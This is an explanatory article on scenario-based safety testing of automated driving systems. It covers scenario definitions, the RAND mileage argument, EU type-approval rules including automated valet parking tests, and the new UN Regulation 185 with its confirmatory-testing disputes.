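# Scenario-based testing of automated driving systems

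## What scenario-based testing is and why miles driven are not enough

Scenario-based testing is a way to assess the safety of self-driving vehicles. Testers put a vehicle, or only its software, through defined traffic situations, such as a car cutting in on a motorway or a child crossing behind a parked van, and check how it responds. The main alternative is to drive a great many miles on ordinary roads and count the crashes. Researchers turned to scenarios because deadly crashes are so rare per mile that no developer can drive far enough to count them before a vehicle goes on sale. Regulators have since written scenarios into approval rules.

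An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, from steering and braking to watching the road. The usual classification comes from the engineering society SAE International, in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a person does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person may have to take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no limits. The term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives a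 traffic-jam chauffeur as an example of Level 3 and a local driverless taxi as an example of Level 4. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can operate at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 afterwards.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which its developers designed it. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first United Nations rules for a Level 3 lane-keeping system allowed it only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical separation between opposing traffic. The vehicle that the system under test controls is called the "ego vehicle". ASAM, a body that standardises simulation file formats, uses this term in its *Terms and definitions* for the vehicle at the centre of a scenario.

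### Use case, scenario and test case

In 2015, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig defined "scene" and "scenario" in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. Engineers had used both words loosely until then, and the group found earlier definitions vague and sometimes contradictory. One definition let a scene last as long as an overtaking manoeuvre, which made it unclear when the scene ended. The group defined a scene as a snapshot of the road and its surroundings, everything that moves or could move, and the state of each participant. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that lead from one to the next.

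A use case is broader than a scenario and describes what the system is for, how it should behave, its boundaries and some situations in which people will use it. For example, a pedestrian stepping out between two parked cars is a scenario within the use case of automated valet parking. A test case is narrower and consists of a scenario plus a pass/fail criterion. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, add that it must also specify the expected behaviour and the test equipment. The choice of criterion can change the result of a test. In the same scenario, an ego vehicle that brakes hard and stops a few centimetres from the car in front passes a test for collisions but fails one for safe distance.

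### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Menzel and colleagues also proposed the three levels of description that most later work uses. A functional scenario is described in words so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each one a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range. Only a concrete scenario can go straight into a test case, because a simulator or track crew needs exact values, such as the speed to drive.

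The usual tool for organizing these quantities is a five-layer model. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) adapted it from an earlier four-layer version. The table describes a single cut-in at all three levels, layer by layer. The numbers are illustrative and stay within the 60 km/h limit of the early lane-keeping rules.

| Layer | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
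|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Straight motorway, two lanes each way | Lane width 3.0–3.75 m | 3.5 m |
| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Speed limit sign ahead | Sign 0–200 m ahead | 150 m |
| 3. Temporary changes | None | None | None |
| 4. Moving objects | A slower car in the next lane moves in ahead of the ego vehicle | Ego speed 30–60 km/h; other car 20–60 km/h and slower than ego; gap 5–50 m | 50 km/h; 40 km/h; 15 m |
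| 5. Environment | Rain | 0.1–10 mm per hour | 2 mm per hour |

In the concrete version, the ego vehicle closes on the other car at 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second. With a gap of 15 metres, the time to collision (TTC) is 5.4 seconds if neither vehicle changes speed or direction. The same ranges also allow an ego speed of 60 km/h, another car at 20 km/h and a gap of 5 metres. The TTC is then 0.45 seconds, and even a system that reacted instantly would have to brake at about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The one-sentence description in plain words therefore covers both a case that any competent system should handle and a case that no system could, and the logical scenario needs a pass criterion that distinguishes between them.

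How dangerous a cut-in is depends on the gap and the speed difference together, so a short gap alone is not enough to make it dangerous. Tenbrock and colleagues searched drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways for low-speed cut-ins, in which the ego vehicle started at no more than 70 km/h, and found 136. Eight of them began with less than 5 metres between the cars, yet the recordings contain no accidents. The combined effect of gap and speed difference is a good reason to vary parameters together rather than one at a time.

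Testers have to choose which parameters to vary. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes a cut-in with three parameters: the initial gap, the ego vehicle's speed and the ratio of the two vehicles' speeds. This description doesn't distinguish an abrupt swerve from a slow lane change. Tenbrock and colleagues list nine parameters, including the distance the other car covers while changing lanes and its position within the lane. One of the nine, the initial distance, can be calculated from the rest, and another has only two values, left and right. Testing ten values for each of the remaining seven would give 20 million concrete scenarios. If each lasted ten seconds, a single simulator running in real time would need more than six years to run them all.

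Testers therefore run a sample of scenarios and have to assume something about the ones in between. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) identify this assumption as smoothness, meaning that a slightly different scenario should produce a slightly different outcome. That seems fair for braking distances, but much less so for software that recognises objects by machine learning, since a minor change in the image can make it mistake one object for another. A system that passes with gaps of 15 and 20 metres would probably pass at 17 metres too, but those two results don't guarantee it.

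The layers also help engineers avoid overlooking things. An engineer who goes through them one by one has to consider roadworks, weather and how the layers affect each other. For example, rain belongs to layer 5 but changes the friction of the road surface in layer 1. The boundaries between layers are not always clear. Bagschik and colleagues put lane markings in layer 1 when they define the model but in layer 2 when they apply it to an example. Scholtes and colleagues later produced a version for cities with a sixth layer for digital information. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds on that version.

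Once the layers are machine-readable, a computer can combine them, and the number of combinations grows fast. Bagschik and colleagues modelled the German rules for motorway design and used a program to generate every valid starting scene. Three vehicles on one three-lane layout, with three possible positions per lane and good weather, gave 1,016 scenes. The program also produced 652 combinations of road layout and traffic rules before adding any vehicles.

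The term "concrete scenario" is still ambiguous. A concrete scenario fixes the starting speeds and the other car's manoeuvre, but it can't fix what the ego vehicle does, because the test is meant to find that out. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) therefore separates concrete scenarios that specify whole trajectories from those that specify only attributes, such as the cut-in in the table.

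### The mileage argument

The standard argument for using scenarios instead of simply driving comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

Take the most favourable case, in which the test fleet kills nobody. Suppose the true rate of deaths is r per mile, the same for every mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). As n grows, this probability shrinks. Once it has fallen to 5%, a clean record would be a surprise from any fleet with a rate of r or worse, and the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than r. For a general confidence level C, setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

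**miles = −ln(1 − C) / r**

To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, an automated fleet must drive a number of miles equal to about 3 divided by the human rate per mile, without a single death. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, the best known at the time, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, less than 0.5% of the required distance.

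The 275 million miles is a minimum. If one person dies, the developer would need about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Even then, the developer would have evidence only that the system is no worse than the average for all American traffic, including drunk drivers and motorcyclists.

Showing that a system is *better* than human drivers takes far more driving. Suppose it is 20% safer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the system about 43. But counts of rare events vary by chance, by roughly the square root of the count, which here is between 6 and 7. The usual test at 95% confidence requires a gap of 1.645 times that variation, or about 11 deaths. The expected gap is also about 11, so the test would miss the improvement half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cutting that risk to one in five would require more than 11 billion miles, or 518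 years of driving for the hundred cars. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

The argument has limits, most of which the original study acknowledges. It is strongest for deaths, because the distance a system must drive without an event falls to 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which a serious developer can manage. However, a system could in principle have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and more fatal ones. The argument also applies mainly before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, so evidence arrives quickly once the public is sharing the road with the cars. The formula also treats all miles alike, although a mile of empty desert highway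 tests a system far less than a mile of school traffic in sleet.

There is a further difficulty, which seems to me the most serious in practice.

The formula assumes that the system stays the same, but developers change their software often. If the hundred cars received an update every month for the twelve and a half years, there would be 150 versions, each with about 1.8 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that a version's death rate is no more than 150 times the human rate. The older miles are still partly relevant because most of the code carries over, but counting them requires an argument, based on something other than mileage, that the change did not matter. Kalra and Paddock observe that even confirming a change in performance would take many millions of miles more. With scenario-based testing, developers can rerun a stored scenario on the new version the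 same night.

They list scenario tests, simulation and pilot projects among the methods that could supplement road driving, and warn that even all of these together may not establish safety before release. Their calculation shows that road driving alone can't establish safety for the rarest harms, but it isn't evidence that any other method can.

### Where the tests run

A concrete scenario can run on any of several platforms, which differ in how much of the vehicle and its surroundings is real.

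| Platform | What is real | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Only the driving software | Testers can run and vary thousands of scenarios cheaply | The result is only as good as the simulated sensors, tyres and traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some physical hardware, such as the onboard computer | Faults in timing and hardware can show up | Real hardware runs in real time, so each test takes longer |
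| Test track | The whole vehicle, in staged traffic | Real braking and real sensors, in a situation that testers control | Expensive, slow and, for some scenarios, dangerous |
| Public road | Everything | Situations turn up that nobody thought of | Testers cannot choose or repeat them, and the dangerous ones are rare |

Zhong and colleagues surveyed simulation studies in 2021 and found that software-in-the-loop was the most popular choice. They cite more than 15 billion simulated miles for Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project. That total exceeds the 11 billion miles in the RAND calculation but doesn't meet the RAND standard, because simulated miles without a crash are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator is accurate, and the software presumably changed many times over those miles.

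### From definitions to approval rules

Much of this vocabulary came from one institute in Braunschweig between 2015 and 2018. Menzel and colleagues discussed their approach with members of PEGASUS, a project that tried to turn scenarios into a working procedure. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with a budget of about 34.5 million euros and 17 German partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen. According to the German Aerospace Center's (DLR) *PEGASUS* page, the federal economics ministry was the contracting authority. The partners worked on a single use case, a Level 3 "highway chauffeur" for speeds up to 130 km/h, and asked how well society should expect it to perform and how to verify that it did.

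The project's procedure starts from the use case and ends in a safety argument. In between, engineers collect recorded drives, accident data and simulator studies, sort them into logical scenarios, attach pass criteria and divide the testing among simulation, test track and road. In simulation, they cover all the logical scenarios and vary the parameters automatically to search for critical cases. On the test track, they run a selection of scenarios, including fixed tests from existing regulations, and compare the measurements with the simulation. Road drives follow guidelines on route, weather and time of day but are not directly linked to the scenario catalogue. They are meant to find what the project's slides call "surprises", which are then added to the database.

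Approval rules followed soon after. In 2020 the United Nations body for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which Tenbrock and colleagues describe as the first binding international rules for Level 3. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes the regulation as forbidding collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation describes its track tests only at the functional level: a car cuts in, a car ahead brakes, or something blocks the lane. The technical service, the organisation that tests vehicles for the approval authority, chooses the speeds and distances. The European Union has since adopted its own scenario rules.

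### Finding a failure, passing a test and estimating a risk

Because of these developments, "scenario-based testing" now refers to three activities that produce different kinds of evidence. Suppose a search program runs 10,000 simulated cut-ins, favouring the more dangerous ones, and finds 12 collisions. If the simulator is sound, the developer learns that the system has a fault and where it is. This does not mean that the system crashes in 0.12% of real cut-ins, because the program sought out dangerous cut-ins and real drivers do not. A search that found no collisions would show little beyond how thoroughly the program had searched.

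If a system passes 15 cut-ins that a regulator specified in advance, the result shows that it met the requirement in those 15 cases, on that day, with that software. Such a test is repeatable and the same for every manufacturer, which is what an approval authority needs. But the cases may not resemble everyday traffic. Regulation 157 specifies a lead car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the hardest braking in the 38 braking scenarios that Tenbrock and colleagues extracted from low-speed motorway traffic was 3.3 metres per second squared.

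Estimating risk means estimating how often the system will crash in use. Testers must know how often each kind of cut-in occurs, and either sample scenarios in proportion to those frequencies or correct for the difference. Neurohr and colleagues point out that sampling by frequency may miss rare combinations of parameters, including some that cause deaths. The estimate also depends on a complete list of scenarios, which is hard to maintain because new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic laws change, and human drivers may start to behave differently around cars that always give way. Neurohr and colleagues conclude that the method must include constant monitoring of the vehicles in use.

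## What the European Union and United Nations rules require

In the European Union, a national authority must approve each new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a procedure called type approval. The approval rules for vehicles that drive with nobody supervising them are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to its preamble, the assessment "relies heavily" on traffic scenarios, and the relevant scenarios depend on what the vehicle is for. The regulation therefore begins with use cases.

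The European Commission's rules cover three uses of automated vehicles. The first is carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi or town shuttle does. The second is "hub-to-hub" driving on a fixed route between two points, such as a lorry's trips between depots. The third is automated valet parking, in which the vehicle parks itself. Level 3 motorway systems fall under the separate UN Regulation No. 157.

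The use case affects what counts as good driving. In ordinary operation, a shuttle with standing passengers must keep its combined acceleration from braking and cornering below 2.4 metres per second squared unless traffic rules specify otherwise, because harder braking could make them fall. From 30 km/h, a shuttle braking at that rate needs 14.5 metres to stop, while a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 5.8 metres.

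### The five parts of the assessment

Annex III of the regulation sets out how an authority checks a system. Only one of its five parts consists of tests.

| Part | Subject | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic scenarios to consider | The Commission supplies a minimum set and the manufacturer adds the rest |
| 2 | Safety concept and safety management | The manufacturer documents them; the authority assesses the concept and audits the organisation |
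| 3 | Tests of the most relevant scenarios | The authority or its technical service conducts or witnesses them |
| 4 | Credibility of simulation tools | The manufacturer documents the tools and the authority reviews the evidence |
| 5 | Reports from vehicles in service | The manufacturer reports to the authorities |

The minimum set in Part 1 covers changing lanes, turning and crossing at junctions, emergency manoeuvres, joining and leaving a motorway, passing a toll station and parking. A manufacturer can leave out scenarios that fall outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), so a town shuttle doesn't need the toll station scenario.

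Some scenarios have numerical requirements. When the vehicle turns into a road or across one, drivers with priority should not normally have to brake for it. If they do, the vehicle must leave them enough time, assuming they take 1.5 seconds to react and brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. The vehicle must also avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. For cut-ins, a formula sets the shortest time to collision at which the vehicle must still avoid a crash.

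The rules for pedestrians depend on whether the system could have seen them. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, and a cyclist in plain view who crosses at no more than 15 km/h. If something hides the person, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. If a child walks out from behind a parked van and a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h brakes to 30 km/h before hitting the child, it meets the numerical minimum. A separate clause requires the vehicle to anticipate hidden pedestrians, so an authority could still object that it should have passed the van more slowly. But this clause sets no numerical limit, so two authorities could apply it differently.

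Manufacturers may also depart from the listed parameters, but they must then document their own measures and assumptions, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and support the assumptions with monitoring data from vehicles in use. A company seeking its first approval is unlikely to have much of that data.

### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

The minimum set is only a starting point. The manufacturer must generate further scenarios to cover the foreseeable critical situations within the ODD, including failures and traffic hazards. If the vehicle depends on remote support, the scenarios must include failures of that support too. The European Commission sorts scenarios into three classes:

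- **Nominal scenarios** are foreseeable, non-critical encounters with other traffic, which the system handles in normal operation.
- **Critical scenarios** require emergency action. They include very unlikely events and conditions that expose a weakness in a system with no broken parts, such as low sun shining into a camera.
- **Failure scenarios** begin with a fault in the driving system or the vehicle. The system may continue normally if enough of it still works, or it may have to stop.

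A cut-in can belong to any of the three classes, depending on the conditions. It is a nominal scenario if the other car moves in with plenty of room, a critical scenario if it moves in with a very short gap in heavy rain, and a failure scenario if the ego vehicle's forward radar stops working just as the car moves in.

The definition of a "critical" scenario includes unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", yet the system must cope with all critical scenarios that are "reasonably foreseeable". A manufacturer could argue that a sufficiently strange event was critical but not reasonably foreseeable, and that a resulting crash therefore did not breach the requirement.

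An appendix describes how to derive the scenarios. The manufacturer first breaks the ODD down into its parts: roads and other infrastructure, weather, moving objects and limits on operation. It then lists what each object might do. The Commission's sample list includes vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, debris and stray shopping trolleys. A second table matches events to suitable responses. The row for the cut-in reads:

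| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Other vehicle cutting-in | Yield, decelerate, stop, follow vehicle |

The row specifies the kinds of behaviour the system needs, but it can't serve as a pass criterion. One of its four listed responses is to stop completely in a motorway lane, which would be dangerous if a car had moved in 50 metres ahead and was pulling away. The table is also only an example, and none of its 16 rows covers animals or debris, although both appear in the list of objects.

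To make these functional or logical scenarios concrete, the manufacturer has to choose parameter values and justify them with recorded driving, accident data or studies of how people drive. According to the appendix, the values for critical scenarios should also go beyond those already observed. For example, the German motorway recordings that Tenbrock and colleagues searched for cut-ins contained no accidents, so a manufacturer that took its ranges only from such recordings would never test a cut-in as severe as one that ends in a crash.

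The European Commission describes two sources of scenarios, data and expert knowledge. Engineers can search recordings for events that have already happened and use established methods of hazard analysis to find ones that have not. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they work out what would happen if each component failed. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Both methods depend on the analysts' imagination, and the regulation has no test for whether they have thought of everything.

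### The track and road tests

Part 3 lists the physical tests. The authority or its technical service must conduct or witness at least those that apply to the vehicle's ODD, and may add others. Simulation can support the approval but cannot replace these tests.

| Test | Where | Examples of what it must include |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Track | At least five minutes of driving, with a lead vehicle that swerves in its lane |
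| Lane changing | Track | A motorcycle approaching from behind; another vehicle moving into the same space |
| Road layouts | Road | T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts |
| Traffic rules and infrastructure | Road | Speed limit signs, a police officer's signals, roadworks |
| Avoiding people and obstacles | Track | A stationary car, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, several obstacles in a row |
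| Ignoring harmless objects | Track | No braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for a small branch or manhole lid |
| Following another vehicle | Track | A lead vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more |
| Cut-in | Track | Cut-ins in which a crash is avoidable and others in which it is not |
| Cut-out | Track | The vehicle ahead swerves and reveals a stationary obstacle |
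| Parking | Road | Parallel and perpendicular spaces, slopes, another vehicle taking the space |
| Driving in a car park | Not specified | A pedestrian who is hidden at first; a small obstacle after a ramp |
| Motorway entry, exit and tolls | Not specified | Vehicles approaching at different speeds; a blocked exit; a closed toll gate |
| Switching between manual and automated driving | Not specified | Doors open and closed; a switch that the system should refuse |

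The test with harmless objects is meant to catch systems that pass the collision tests by braking for everything. A vehicle that makes an emergency stop for every twig would pass a test with a dummy pedestrian, but other drivers would run into the back of it.

Before the tests, the manufacturer declares the system's limits. The authority then chooses the combinations of test conditions, such as speed, target and road curvature. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its software to known values, though the kinds of scenario are public. The authority must record its choices so that someone else could repeat the test.

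The authority separately tests how the system reacts to faults in individual units, which testers simulate by feeding in false signals. If a failure prevents the system from driving, the system must stop the vehicle in the safest possible place. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe.

### What the tests leave to the manufacturer

Passing the tests shows that a vehicle can handle specific situations at specific parameter values. The results must also match the manufacturer's description of the system, so passing is some evidence that the description is accurate. A vehicle with a serious defect in ordinary situations is unlikely to pass by luck.

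But they can't cover much of the parameter space. For the cut-in described in the previous section, ten values for each of seven parameters make 10 million combinations, and the choice of left or right doubles that to 20 million. A track crew that ran one every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 380 years. The European Commission requires that the selected test cases provide "sufficient test coverage" of all scenarios, parameters and environmental influences, but it does not define "sufficient" or give a number. In the part on the safety concept, assessors *may* analyse coverage and set minimum thresholds. They must also check that the manufacturer's validation plans are robust, for example by looking for "reasonable coverage".

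For everything the authority does not test, the manufacturer must demonstrate in its safety concept that the vehicle stays under safe control. The safety concept has to meet two targets. Putting the vehicle into service must not increase overall risk compared with human driving (a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a guide), and risk must not rise in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. A system that halved rear-end crashes but hit more cyclists could meet the first target and fail the second. To prove that the system meets both, the manufacturer needs to know how often human drivers crash in each kind of scenario, and such figures are much harder to obtain than national totals.

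The authority spot-checks this argument. If the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk is legally acceptable for the vehicle's entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its processes for design, testing, staff training, incident reports and updates. A certificate for these processes lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

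### Automated valet parking as an example

Valet parking has the most detailed tests of any use case. A driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, and the car finds a space by itself and later returns. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to sell driverless vehicles in the EU under a small-series scheme limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. In the preamble to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission concludes that it is now appropriate to lift this limit, starting with valet parking. It reasons that systems ready for large-scale production already exist and that new UN rules on steering and braking allow cars with such systems to comply with the ordinary approval rules.

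The articles of the amendment add the safety requirements that the Commission considered necessary before it allowed unlimited numbers, but they do not change the limit themselves. They took effect on 24 March 2026. They also widen the automated parking use case, which the 2022 text restricted to cars that a person could also drive, in predefined parking facilities. It now covers any vehicle with an automated parking feature, within whatever ODD the manufacturer declares.

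An automated parking system may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a suitable maximum for the car park. Because the speed is low, the Commission removed the allowances for difficult emergencies, so the system must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, including those that cut in or cross. It must therefore avoid hitting the child behind the parked van, where a speed reduction of 20 km/h would otherwise be enough.

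No vehicle can meet this requirement literally, because a person can always step out closer than the car's stopping distance. In practice, the manufacturer has to choose a low speed wherever the view is poor. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 5.8 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 0.64 metres from 10 km/h, plus the distance it travels during its reaction time.

Many of the tests use a "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, and the definition sets no minimum size. This is a weakness because a manufacturer whose system can't detect a crawling toddler could in principle declare a standing child as the smallest object and pass. Preventing this depends on an alert approval authority, which can demand additional scenarios and sets the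 pass criteria. The 2022 regulation also directs the authority to pay special attention to children and prams in car parks.

Testers place the object on the car's intended path in eight positions, where the car park has them:

1. in the middle of the path, at least one vehicle length from the parking space
2. in the middle of the path, behind a curve
3. near the top of a downward ramp
4. on the flat just beyond a downward ramp
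5. in the centre of a parking space
6. near the bottom of an upward ramp
7. on the flat just beyond an upward ramp
8. behind a curve on a ramp

In the four positions at the ends of ramps, the object must be within one metre of the point where the slope becomes constant or the floor becomes flat, presumably because sensors have trouble with changes of slope. An object 40 centimetres tall, placed one metre down a 15% slope, rises only 25 centimetres above the level of the floor the car is coming from. Software that discards low readings as part of the ground might discard the object too.

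For example, a system for a multi-storey car park might have a declared maximum speed of 10 km/h and a dummy of a small child as its smallest object. For the fourth position, testers put the dummy on the floor just past the foot of the ramp while the car is already driving itself. The car must detect the dummy, stop before reaching it, and continue after the testers remove it. They can test several positions during one trip.

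The other tests include all three classes of scenario. In the nominal scenarios, the car has to drive from the drop-off point to a space and back, and give way to other vehicles. In the critical scenarios, a person or object crosses its path, comes towards it or approaches from the side, sometimes from a hidden position. Testers also cover a sensor and put out objects that are hard for sensors to detect, such as those with reflective surfaces or little contrast with the background. In the failure scenarios, they cut the wireless link, disconnect a sensor and cause faults in the car and in the car park's equipment. Some systems rely on cameras or other sensors in the building, but the manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance even if another company operates them.

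The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, based on the general requirements. The scenarios are the same throughout the Union, but the criteria can differ between authorities. For example, the amendment sets no minimum distance between the stopped car and the dummy, so one authority might accept five centimetres and another might require half a metre.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

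The United Nations relies more on the manufacturer's argument. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, with support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new rules are much broader than the earlier Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

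The UN rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country in the 1998 agreement must start a process to bring the rules into national law. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

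Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member countries six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them object; otherwise it will take effect when the six months end, in late January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, lists the elements of the UN text as a safety management system, testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles enter use. The EU regulation has close equivalents of all of these, but the two texts differ in emphasis. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the UN drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring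 than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A robotaxi company might claim that its vehicles handle cut-ins at least as well as a competent and careful driver. It might argue that the tested gaps and speeds represent traffic in the city where the taxis operate, and that the tested version behaves like the version on the road. The evidence would be simulation results, track measurements and records of real drives. An assessor can challenge any of the three parts, for instance because the evidence, though sound, may come from a city with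 much calmer traffic.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the safety-case approach with a single fixed measure of performance. One advantage of a safety case is that the same rules can cover a parking system and a motorway lorry. A fixed list of tests would also become outdated quickly, and manufacturers could design their systems to pass it. However, the rigour of a safety case depends on the person who reviews it. A manufacturer knows its system far better than any authority does, and chooses which evidence to present. The drafters address this problem mainly through confirmatory testing.

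### How assessors choose confirmatory tests

In confirmatory testing, the assessor runs some tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation of this testing that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. Under that explanation, the choice of scenarios depends on the automated driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider how the system works and what the manufacturer claims for it. The assessor can test inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and can run virtual tests if the simulation tools are suitable for that use.

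Suppose the robotaxi company declares an ODD of city streets at up to 50 km/h in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour. An assessor might run a cut-in at 40 km/h in dry weather to check the company's results. A second cut-in, at 50 km/h in the heaviest permitted rain, would test the limit of the ODD, where a system is likely to have the least margin. A third test, in even heavier rain, would check whether the vehicle detects that it has left its ODD and stops safely.

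Discussions in 2026 addressed whether assessors can demand more scenarios than the manufacturer has tested. SAE, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, proposed wording to clarify how confirmatory tests relate to the review of the manufacturer's own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a version in which an assessor who sees a need for additional scenarios or variations must inform the manufacturer and request further test evidence, "under agreed upon protocols". Confirmatory tests would verify that the manufacturer's testing was accurate, except for road drives that cannot be repeated exactly. SAE preferred "accurate" to the earlier word "trustworthy".

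The change of word matters because checking accuracy only means repeating a test and comparing the results. This can catch false or careless reports, but not scenarios the manufacturer never thought of. To find those, the assessor needs the power to request new tests. SAE's wording includes this power, although the manufacturer would have a say in how to run them. The EU regulation lets the authority request additional scenarios within the ODD without first agreeing on the method with the manufacturer. Under SAE's version, both sides would accept the resulting evidence, which is a practical advantage, but a reluctant manufacturer could use the negotiations to resist testing.

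Assessors and manufacturers may also get different results. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposal, posted in July 2026, for handling an apparent breach in a confirmatory test. The assessor passes the results to the manufacturer, who runs the same test. If the manufacturer finds the same problem, it has to develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If it does not, the two discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This protects a manufacturer from a badly run test. However, a system that fails one run in twenty would usually pass the manufacturer's single repeat, and the two would then dispute which run counts.

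All these proposals concern a guidance document that will accompany the two UN texts. The document could come to a vote in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), about two months after the earliest date Regulation 185 can take effect. Some countries wanted the guidance sooner, while others warned that changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations.

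### Disputes over the new UN rules

Work on amendments began before Regulation 185 was in force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that the regulation's requirements and assessment clauses do not match. Some requirements have no specific assessment clause, some assessment clauses correspond to no requirement, and in other cases the wording differs enough to cause problems. The UK put several options to the drafting group: keep the assessment chapter as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, move its contents into other chapters, or delete it.

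The mismatch could matter in practice because of mutual recognition. If a requirement has no assessment clause, one authority may test it thoroughly while another accepts a sentence in the safety case, and a vehicle that the second authority approves can then be sold in the first one's country. Deleting the assessment chapter would remove the contradictions but leave authorities with even less shared guidance on how to check a claim. Aligning the two chapters seems better, though it would take longer.

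A smaller dispute concerned a proposal by the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), experts reviewing the draft in May noted that it already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether including animals in the definition would require a vehicle to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a later meeting. The definition affects how hard a car should brake for a deer on the road, which a scenario list can leave unsettled even if it includes the deer.

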